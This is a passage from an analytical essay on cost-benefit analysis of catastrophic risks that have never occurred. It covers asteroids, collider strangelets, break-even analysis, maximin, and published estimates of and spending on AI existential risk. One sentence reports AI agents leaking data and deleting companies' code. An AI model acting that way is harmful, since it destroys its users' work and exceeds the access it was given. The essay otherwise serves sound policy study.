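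The omission matters even more for repeals. If a rule against the pollutant already existed, repealing it would appear to save $100 million a year but would leave the country $400 million a year worse off. Under the ten-for-one order, the agency could count that $100 million towards the savings it needs before it can issue a new rule.

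## Can the analysis correct judgment about a harm that has never happened?

Analysts can estimate how many people dirty air kills because many people have breathed it and some of them have died. There is no such record for a never-materialized risk, a feared harm that has never happened, such as a physics experiment destroying the Earth or AI causing a catastrophe. An analyst can still multiply the loss by a probability, but can't get that probability by counting past cases.

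Harms that have never happened are a problem for the cognitive argument for cost-benefit analysis. With a familiar hazard, the analysis corrects availability bias by replacing people's impression of how often it happens with its recorded frequency. A harm that has never happened has no recorded frequency, so someone has to judge its probability, and the same biases may shape that judgment.

### Nothing to recall

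If people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, they are likely to neglect one that has no examples. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, contrasts such dangers with the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn from a shrinking catch and agree on limits, but a catastrophe that happens only once gives no such warning. Wiener attributes the resulting neglect to an "unavailability" heuristic. He thinks the best reason for precaution here is that we can't learn from experience, not that the danger is uncertain. He also finds that experts worry about such dangers more than the public does, which reverses the pattern that troubled Breyer.

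The evidence for this neglect is mostly indirect. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, relies on studies of floods. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. When dams stop small floods, people take fewer precautions, and the rare large floods then do so much more damage that the yearly average rises. Yudkowsky suggests that people may similarly underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it. A volcanic eruption about 75,000 years ago may have come close to causing it, but the eruption predates written records.

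The comparison is plausible, but researchers can't test beliefs about extinction the way they test beliefs about floods. Floods recur, so researchers can compare people's beliefs with the record and show that they underestimate the risk. Extinction would happen only once, so there is no record from which to learn the correct estimate.

Vivid stories can also push people's estimates up, since added detail makes a scenario easier to picture even though it makes it less likely. Yudkowsky describes an experiment from the early 1980s in which one group of professional forecasters judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although its scenario was a special case of the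 first. In another of the 1993 insurance experiments by Eric Johnson and colleagues, business students about to travel to Thailand offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but a different group offered only $7.44 for insurance covering the whole trip.

A detailed reassurance can mislead in the same way. When a technology is safe only if five separate safeguards all work, a confident description of them may make people feel safer than they should.

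Availability therefore doesn't predict whether people will overestimate or underestimate the risk of a harm that has never happened. They may ignore the harm until someone makes a film about it, then fear the version in the film too much. An official who wanted to correct public opinion would need to know the harm's probability before deciding whether to raise or lower people's concern.

### Asteroids have a record

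No asteroid has killed a large number of people in recorded history, so this danger is about as hard to recall as any. Scientists can still use craters on the Moon and telescopes that track asteroids to estimate how often impacts occur.

NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) estimated that about 1,100 objects more than a kilometre wide pass near the Earth and that one hits it about every half million years. Smaller objects that can get through the atmosphere arrive about once in a thousand years. NASA expected the remaining risk to average about 300 casualties a year once existing searches had found most of the largest objects. A better search, costing $236 million to $397 million, would cut that to fewer than 30 a year.

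At $10 million each, avoiding 270 casualties a year would be worth $2.7 billion, several times the cost of the entire search. This somewhat overstates the search's value, because a catalogue of asteroids can't stop one and NASA used casualties partly as a stand-in for property damage. But the margin is large, and the calculation doesn't depend on anyone being afraid of asteroids.

NASA's estimates of asteroid risk are less reliable than they look. In 2003, NASA attributed 53% of the remaining risk to tsunamis and 30% to worldwide disruption of the climate. Its *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (2017) attributed only about 1% to tsunamis and 95% to climate disruption. It also lowered the estimate of casualties to about 180 a year, valued at $757 million, and raised the estimated cost of a search to between $750 million and $2 billion. Both studies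 still concluded that a search for 90% of dangerous asteroids more than 140 metres wide was worth its cost. A physical record limits errors enough that even a large one doesn't change the decision.

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, reached a similar conclusion in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. As Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, Posner divided what governments were spending on a danger each year by the loss it would cause, which gives the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right. Governments were spending about $4 million a year on asteroids. An asteroid two kilometres wide might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion if each life is valued at $2 million, so the spending made sense only if the yearly chance of an impact was about 1 in 750 million. The estimated chance was 1 in 250,000, or 3,000 times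 higher.

### A particle accelerator has none

Posner applied the same approach to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which began smashing heavy atomic nuclei together in 2000. The fear was that a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert whatever it touched into more of the same. If the strangelet kept growing, it could reduce the Earth to a sphere about 100 metres across.

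Most physicists thought this practically impossible. A strangelet would have to be stable and negatively charged and stay that way as it grew, and they considered each of these very unlikely. Cosmic rays had also been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. But in 1999 *The Sunday Times* ran an article titled "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recalls that physicists were poor at reassuring people because they never rule anything out completely. The article quoted one as saying that any risk was astonishingly unlikely but that he couldn't prove there was none.

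Teams connected with Brookhaven and with CERN, the European physics laboratory, used the survival of the Moon and other bodies to calculate upper limits on the risk. Posner used a figure between the two teams' results, 1 in 10 million a year. He valued the loss of everyone alive, plus an equal number of future people, at $600 trillion. Over ten years, discounted at 3%, the expected cost of the risk was about $500 million. Subtracting this from the collider's net benefit of $400 million left a net loss of about $100 million.

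That result depends almost entirely on the inputs. Posner valued each life at only $50,000, reasoning that people would pay very little to avoid a tiny risk. Parson finds his reasons unpersuasive, and a more typical figure is about 100 times higher. The table repeats the calculation with the teams' limits.

| Yearly probability | Origin | Cost of the risk at $50,000 a life | Cost of the risk at $5 million a life |
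|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 billion | Brookhaven team, lowest | $10,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 500 million | CERN team | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | Posner | $500 million | $50 billion |
| 1 in 500,000 | Brookhaven team, middle | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| 1 in 50,000 | Brookhaven team, highest | $100 billion | $10 trillion |

The collider is worth building wherever the cost of the risk is less than $400 million, which is true of three of the ten figures. Each probability is an upper limit, not a best estimate, so the true chance could be far lower or zero. The $400 million is no more certain, because it assumes benefits of $250 million a year. Wiener reports in his 2005 review of the book that Posner called his estimate of the collider's benefits a "wild guess".

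These probabilities also mean something different from the asteroid figures. Kapusta contrasts the risk with a lottery, where somebody eventually wins if people keep buying tickets at odds of 1 in 5 million. The collider could run forever without destroying anything, because the laws of nature either allow a dangerous strangelet or they don't. The probability reflects physicists' uncertainty about those laws, so a longer record of accidents elsewhere wouldn't help them estimate it.

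Parson credits the exercise with making people ask what the collider was for and who should decide whether to run it. He doubts that it made the decision more rational, because defensible numbers are so easy to find for either answer. Someone already afraid of strangelets could have finished the calculation just as afraid, with figures to support the fear.

### How large a cut in the risk would be enough?

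Break-even analysis avoids some of this difficulty by working backwards. The analyst leaves the uncertain benefit blank and calculates how large it would have to be for the policy to be worth its cost. For a catastrophe, the formula is:

required cut in probability = cost of the policy ÷ loss from the catastrophe

At $10 million per life, a disaster that killed all 340 million people in the United States would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. If a rule meant to prevent it costs $10 billion, dividing that cost by the loss gives about 0.000003, so the rule is worth having if it cuts the chance of the disaster by at least 3 in a million.

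The calculation makes sense even though a loss of $3.4 quadrillion is far more money than Americans have. The value of a statistical life describes small changes in risk, and the required cut in risk is small. The rule costs about $29 per person, and a person who values safety at the usual rate would pay about $30 to cut their own chance of dying by 3 in a million.

The formula narrows a vague dispute about whether a disaster is "realistic" to the question of how much the rule reduces its probability, but someone still has to estimate that reduction. If the rule cuts the chance by 1 in 100,000, it is worth $34 billion, more than three times its cost. If it cuts the chance by 1 in 10 million, it is worth $340 million, and 97% of the money is wasted. Participants in the 2001 study by Kunreuther and colleagues would pay the same to insure against either of these risks, the largest and smallest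 in the study. An expert may understand the difference and still have no evidence about which figure applies.

Break-even analysis therefore works best when all plausible estimates of the risk reduction fall on the same side of the break-even point. If experts agreed that the rule would cut the risk by at least 1 in 10,000, the government could adopt it without settling their other disagreements. It could drop the rule if they agreed that the total risk was below 1 in 100 million, because the rule could not reduce the risk by more than that.

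The difficult cases are in between, where both the chance of the disaster and the rule's effect on it are unknown. If the chance is 1%, the rule needs to reduce it by only about one part in 3,400. Nobody can measure so small an effect, or even be sure of its direction, though almost any sensible precaution might seem able to achieve it. In his 2005 review, Wiener warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can cause another. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit us.

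Posner's method skips this step because it compares spending with the size of the risk, not with how much the spending would reduce it. As Parson points out, the right amount to spend on a terrible danger is nothing if no measure can reduce it. If a cheap measure can eliminate the danger, the right amount may be far less than the expected loss. Posner's calculation for asteroids shows that the danger deserves more attention, but deciding what to buy required NASA's study of telescopes.

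### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Even when scientists produce a very low probability, the figure assumes that their argument is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this can matter. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is 1 in a billion, but the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the last two figures gives 1 in a million, so the overall chance of catastrophe is about 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

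A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. High-stakes experiments have also gone wrong. In 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million because they had overlooked a nuclear reaction.

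The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years before a flaw in its safety assessment was pointed out. The assessment relied on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived so far. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because a destroyed planet has no observers left. They used estimates of when planets form to avoid this problem, and put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year. That was reassuring, but a group of eminent physicists had missed the flaw.

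Physicists have sometimes offered far lower odds. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance that somebody made a mistake in deriving such a number is vastly larger than the number itself, so the estimate alone doesn't establish that the risk is small enough to ignore.

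Ord and colleagues consider the objection that an unknown flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower. They reply that a stated risk of 1 in a billion could fall only slightly but rise a great deal, so doubt should raise the estimate. If the stated risk were 10%, a possible error would barely change it. They add that even if there is a 90% chance that their own method is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the overall risk is about 1 in 10 million, 100 times what the report states.

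The formula's weak point is its estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in the argument that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. If that chance were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the overall risk would be only 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest figure to estimate, and it is another judgment made without past cases to draw on. Their formula therefore corrects false confidence in a low estimate without providing a better one.

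A second, independent argument for safety reduces the chance that every argument is wrong. The later assessment of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments. The first was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that any that didn't would be unable to shed their electric charge quickly, in which case the collider's black holes could be dangerous only if those made by cosmic rays were too. The third was that if both claims were wrong, any black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. In the break-even example, eliminating a risk of 1 in a million would be worth $3.4 billion, so the risk would not justify a $10 billion rule, but it would easily justify paying for another safety study.

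### Can a tiny probability justify any cost?

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman raised a more radical problem with his dismal theorem, which he applied to climate change. According to the theorem, expected harm can be infinite when the distribution of possible harms has a fat tail, meaning that as outcomes get more extreme, their probability falls too slowly for them to be ignored. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (2012) that catastrophes tend to follow this pattern.

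An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In one standard model, it is worth 100 times as much to someone who has lost 90% of what they consume, 10,000 times as much after a 99% loss, and a million times as much after a 99.9% loss. If the 90% loss has a 1 in 100 chance and each larger loss is ten times less likely than the one before, multiplying value by probability gives 1, 10 and 100. The total grows without limit as larger losses are added, so under this model society should be willing to give up almost everything today to guarantee one dollar to people in the future. If each loss were instead 1,000 times less likely than the one before, the terms would be 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the total would settle at about 1.1.

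Weitzman thought the fat-tailed case was realistic because data are limited. We can learn little from ordinary years about how likely the worst ones are, and this uncertainty fattens the tail. He didn't recommend spending everything on the climate. He avoided the infinite result by capping how bad things could get, then pointed out that the answer depended heavily on the cap. In the example, a cap at three steps gives a total of 111, and a cap at four gives 1,111.

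William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem's infinite result holds only under two special conditions: the tail must be fat enough, and the value of the last scrap of consumption must rise without limit. He thought the second was unrealistic, because a society that accepted it would pay almost anything to remove the smallest chance of extinction. Governments could also learn and change course. In his own model, disaster required a combination of a very sensitive climate, steeply rising damage and a failure to respond.

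Nordhaus is right about the infinity. An infinite loss would also be useless to a regulator, because every way of ending the world would deserve unlimited spending and nobody could rank them. Wiener observes in the 2005 review that the number of imaginable catastrophes grows without limit as one considers ever lower probabilities. But Weitzman's practical warning still holds. When most of the expected harm is in outcomes that nobody has seen, the result of a cost-benefit analysis may depend on an assumption about the tail that few readers will notice.

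### Knightian uncertainty and maximin

Sunstein agrees that sometimes nobody can assign probabilities, a situation known as Knightian uncertainty and a central subject of his 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe*. He thinks a regulator in that situation may reasonably use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the maximin rule with a choice between two gambles. The first pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the outcomes are, the second is clearly better. Gardiner borrows three conditions for using maximin from John Rawls, who relied on it in his theory of justice: the chooser can't assign reliable probabilities, cares little about what the riskier option might gain, and could hardly accept that option's worst outcome.

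Economists have often objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin, because the rule requires giving up any gain, however likely, to avoid a disaster, however unlikely. Sunstein answers that this objection relies on probabilities that nobody has under Knightian uncertainty. He takes more seriously the objection that Rawls's conditions make the rule trivial, since people who care little about the gains should obviously avoid the disaster. In real disputes, precautions are expensive and people care a great deal about what they would lose. Banning a new technology might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also prevent cures for diseases.

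Sunstein therefore wants a rough cost-benefit analysis of whether to follow maximin at all. The case for the rule is weaker when the worst outcomes of the options are about equally bad, when the riskier option offers much larger gains, or when avoiding the worst outcome is very expensive. In one example, a technology might produce net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would ban it because a loss of $10 million is worse than nothing, but Sunstein would allow it because the possible loss is small and the possible gain is large.

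This compromise is sensible, and it shows that some weighing of costs and benefits is possible without probabilities. But it still needs a way to exclude far-fetched disasters. Sunstein points out that a society applying maximin to hundreds of possible catastrophes could spend everything it had and leave nothing for dangers that were nearly certain. Gardiner would apply the rule only to realistic threats, but calling a threat realistic is a judgment about its probability, even if nobody gives a number. A regulator who dismisses strangelets as science fiction but considers engineered viruses realistic may be relying on physics and biology, or on which threat has been in the news.

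Earlier uses of such arguments also give reason for caution. Scholars have made them against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and Sunstein says those examples now look badly out of date.

Sunstein regards pure Knightian uncertainty as fairly rare in regulation. More often, an agency can at least give a range for a risk, such as between 1% and 5%, and break-even analysis may then be enough. When an agency can't give a range and waiting for more evidence would be imprudent, he supports strong precautions against a genuine catastrophe and accepts that governments will sometimes take too many. This is a large concession, because he began by defending cost-benefit analysis as a cure for excessive fear.

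### The case for a best guess

Other defenders of cost-benefit analysis don't think the concession is necessary. The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, Richard's son, argue that agencies should put a figure on uncertain benefits even if it is only a best guess. An agency that refuses to guess still has to decide whether to regulate, and its decision implies a figure. If the agency publishes the figure, others can criticise it and the agency can revise it as evidence comes in.

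Phillips-Robins makes a similar case for catastrophic risks. He cites Milton Friedman's claim that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices reveal one. Someone who says we can't estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway, but still takes the subway to work, evidently thinks the chance is small.

Phillips-Robins also discusses the Dutch book argument, which is meant to show that ignoring the rules of probability is irrational. A person might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a pandemic starts this decade, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if one doesn't. That person has spent $1.20 to win exactly $1. The usual reply is that nobody has to accept strange bets. He grants this but points out that a policymaker can't decline to choose between acting and not acting.

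*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which applies the same reasoning to AI, cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which engineers warned against launching in 1986 even though they had no large statistical trials to rely on. Their evidence was better than what anyone has for an unprecedented technology, but the paper treats this as a difference of degree. Doing nothing is just one of the options, and rough expert judgment is all there is for choosing among them.

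Sunstein accepts that choices reveal subjective probabilities but doubts that this settles much, because we could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. A probability inferred from a choice describes the chooser and may contain no information about the danger.

A published guess is still better than a hidden one, because people can argue with it. But its main advantage, the chance to correct it, is weakest for a harm that has never happened. An agency that guesses how many injuries a new guard rail will prevent can count injuries a few years later. If it guesses that a catastrophe has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, it will learn almost nothing from fifty years without one, since that would be likely even if the true chance were ten times higher or ten times lower.

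Analysts have to rely more on other checks. Ord and colleagues recommend testing a model on smaller and more common accidents that it also predicts, and having independent groups repeat the calculation. They also favour dividing experts into a blue team that assesses a risk and a red team that tries to prove the danger is real. The physicist Francesco Calogero had proposed this for Brookhaven in 2000, and Richard Posner agreed, because he suspected the committee's members wanted the experiments to go ahead. Kapusta thinks such a committee is fair because physicists enjoy attacking one another's work.

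These checks can catch a flawed step in the reasoning or an expert with a stake in the result, but they are less likely to catch an impression that both teams share. If everyone involved has seen the same films, the red team and the blue team may agree on 1 in 100,000 because it feels about right, and the $10 billion rule will then appear to be worth more than three times its cost.

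## What do cost-benefit calculations of AI catastrophe show?

Several researchers have tried to apply cost-benefit analysis to AI catastrophe, as Richard Posner did to the risk from the particle accelerator, and they have the same trouble estimating a probability. Most conclude that governments should spend far more on precautions. They largely agree on the value of the lives at stake, so their results depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they think a precaution would reduce that risk.

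### From Covid to $100,000 a person

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with the risk from Covid-19. The pandemic's mortality risk was roughly 0.3%, and people cut back so much on economic activity that the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice to reduce it could be worthwhile.

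He admits that the comparison has many limits. It shows what Americans did about Covid, not what they should have done. Availability bias may also have affected the benchmark itself, because Covid was very easy to picture in 2020 and fear may have inflated the response. However, using an earlier model that assumed a mortality rate of 0.44%, Jones and two colleagues estimated that people would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, which suggests that the response was not inflated.

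His main calculation doesn't depend on the comparison. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, but removing the risk protects the rest of someone's life, perhaps 40 years. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of income. This figure excludes any value for future generations.

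### How much risk would the money remove?

Nobody knows how to remove the whole risk, so Jones has to assume something about what spending achieves. In his rough version, raising spending by 1% reduces the risk by 0.01% of its size. He multiplies this effectiveness by the risk and by the value of a life, measured in years of average consumption:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP

The 180 is $10 million divided by $56,000, the average American's yearly consumption.

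His fuller model starts with a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Half of that risk is impossible to remove at any price, and spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the rest. If *n* is total spending in years of national income, then:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^n

In the model, spending one year's income reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's reduces it to 0.625%. The model's best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

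Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other uncertain inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In 33% it was zero, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When he raised the maximum risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and his modelling suggests at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

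These results are hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million. In the main case, ten years of spending adds up to 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000 per person. That spending reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 per person at that value. The table makes the same comparison for some of the model's other cases.

| Assumption | Best spending in the model, per year | Cut in risk (percentage points) | Value of the cut, per person | Cost over ten years, per person |
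|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% of GDP | 0.33 | $33,000 | $88,000 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.11 | $11,000 | $46,000 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 0.80 | $80,000 | $130,000 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.07 | $7,000 | $33,000 |
| A year's income removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.43 | $43,000 | $70,000 |

The cost exceeds the value in every row, apparently because the model counts ten years of spending toward the reduction in risk but subtracts only one year of lost consumption. If it subtracted all ten, even the first dollar spent in the main case would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

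Precautions against AI may still be worth the money. They would be a waste if spending a year's national income, about $31 trillion, removed only a quarter of the danger, but that assumption is a guess and may be far too pessimistic. A simpler test is how much spending 1% of GDP a year would have to reduce the risk. Over ten years, it would cost about $3.1 trillion. The loss if all Americans died would be $3.4 quadrillion, so the spending would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of that disaster by about 0.09 percentage points, which is about one-eleventh of a 1% risk.

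### What the model leaves out

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he calls it admirably bold but doubts the comparison with Covid. The pandemic caused identifiable deaths and the cost of fighting it was fairly clear, while an AI catastrophe and the benefits of spending to prevent one are more speculative. He suggests also comparing AI with climate change, because its trends are more predictable and its disasters more concrete. The United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% on preventing climate change, far less than the model's recommended spending on AI.

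Lashkari also points out that some catastrophes might not kill anyone. AI could cause mass unemployment or concentrate political power in a few hands. The value of a statistical life doesn't measure these losses, so a model that counts only deaths leaves them out. Such catastrophes also make expert surveys harder to use, because a respondent who expects humanity to lose control of its future may not expect everyone to die.

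His most important objection is that safety spending and AI development aren't separate choices. The model takes AI's progress as given and calculates how much to spend on making AI safer. Most actual proposals would also affect how fast companies develop AI, so their costs include any benefits of AI that they delay or prevent.

The model also assumes a single decision, whereas a government can learn as it goes. Lashkari suggests allowing for people who dislike acting on unknown probabilities and prefer to plan for the worst plausible one. This would raise spending if they were unsure how large the danger is, but could lower spending if they were unsure whether precautions work.

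### A $400 billion programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley price a list of measures rather than use a general formula. They aim to show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations. Some longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's distant future, argue that failing to bring future generations into existence would be an overwhelming moral loss. Shulman and Thornley think a government that acted on this view would impose extreme burdens on people alive today and lose their support.

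They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next century, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together, these imply about a 17% chance of at least one such catastrophe over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since such an event would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

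Their programme includes vaccine research, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the chance of a catastrophe reduces each American's risk of death by 0.055 points.
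2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

The programme's benefits exceed its cost even with a low value of a life and a high discount rate. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more realistic. With that cut, a life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

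The weak point is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ from ours only in the things we are unsure about, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but it is a judgment about plausibility, and the thought experiment restates it without adding evidence. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme would fail a cost-benefit test if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

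Most of the programme's money would go towards preventing pandemics, and the case for spending it doesn't depend on this judgment. Covid may have cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the programme, and there is no similar record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their benefits.

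### Smaller disasters and insurers' estimates

Break-even analysis is easier for AI accidents that fall well short of extinction. In October 2025, the research organisation RAND published a report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger on when the benefits of different AI precautions justify their costs. They considered prevention, mitigation and response. Jackson explains in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that their scenarios drew on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more.

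A precaution that costs $200 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented at least one $1 billion incident every five years. If such incidents are fairly common, regulators can check that rate against experience, which they can't do for extinction.

Jackson expects such accidents to be common. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. AI agents already leak data and delete companies' code, and he argues that enough similar or worse incidents could cancel out much of AI's value. A country that managed them well might therefore gain more from AI than one that developed it first. This gives governments a reason to take precautions even if they reject every estimate of extinction risk, but it doesn't establish how much they should spend on preventing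 extinction.

Insurers could help estimate the damage from larger disasters. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. AI Frontiers describes one of the terrorism scenarios, in which a bomb in a shipping container destroys much of a port and disrupts world trade. Such an exercise would improve the estimate of the loss and build expertise, but it wouldn't supply the probability, because insurers would assume that the event happens.

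### What the published probabilities imply

Jones takes his evidence on probability from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. It was 5% when the question asked about the next 100 years.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who had been unusually good at predicting ordinary political and economic events, gave a median of 0.38%. Ord's 2020 estimate of 10% over a century and Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of more than 10% by 2070 are also widely cited.

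These figures cover different periods, so the table converts each to a risk per decade, assuming the risk is constant, and multiplies it by $10 million.

| Estimate | Stated chance | Chance per decade | Value of removing it, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, published 2024 | 5% in 100 years | 0.51% | $51,000 |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 0.39% | $39,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | $5,000 |
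| Carlsmith, 2021 | 10% by 2070 | 2.1% | $210,000 |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% in 100 years | 1.05% | $105,000 |

The highest figure is about 40 times the lowest. All five estimates predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. The risk also may not be constant across the century. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years should put most of the century's risk in this decade, which could multiply the value several times.

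The largest values also rely on extrapolation, because researchers usually derive the value of a statistical life from risks of around 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size may not be able to pay $210,000 to avoid one 210 times larger.

The estimates don't all describe the same event either. Three of the five include outcomes in which humanity loses its future but many people survive. A RAND scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would not be easy. A reader who agrees might assign a fairly high probability to a disaster that kills millions and a much lower one to extinction.

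### Are these probabilities good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of AI extinction. In a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, they argue that these estimates rest only on personal judgment, because there is no set of similar past events to draw on and no physical theory like the one behind asteroid forecasts.

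Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions doesn't make a forecaster's estimate of AI catastrophe reliable, because forecasters prove their skill on fairly common events. Someone who always says 1% when the true chance is 1 in 10,000 will look almost as accurate as a perfect forecaster until there are thousands of cases to check. They also object on grounds of legitimacy, since a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can assess, and a number that reasonable people can reject isn't enough.

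The disagreement among forecasters supports them. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together informed people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, to discuss their reasons at length. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, so the discussion hardly reduced the gap.

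Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates needn't be accurate, because it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value. They also point to evidence other than frequencies, such as near misses and trends in AI's abilities. Other defenders of using best guesses argue that a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do about it.

This reply answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection well for cheap policies but poorly for very expensive ones. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI safety is worth spending if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That reduction is about 3% of the superforecasters' estimate of the risk over a decade and 0.15% of Ord's. A research programme might plausibly achieve either, so a government could fund it without deciding whose estimate is right. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would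 have to cut the risk by 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is more than the entire risk the superforecasters estimate for a decade.

### Could the forecasters have availability bias?

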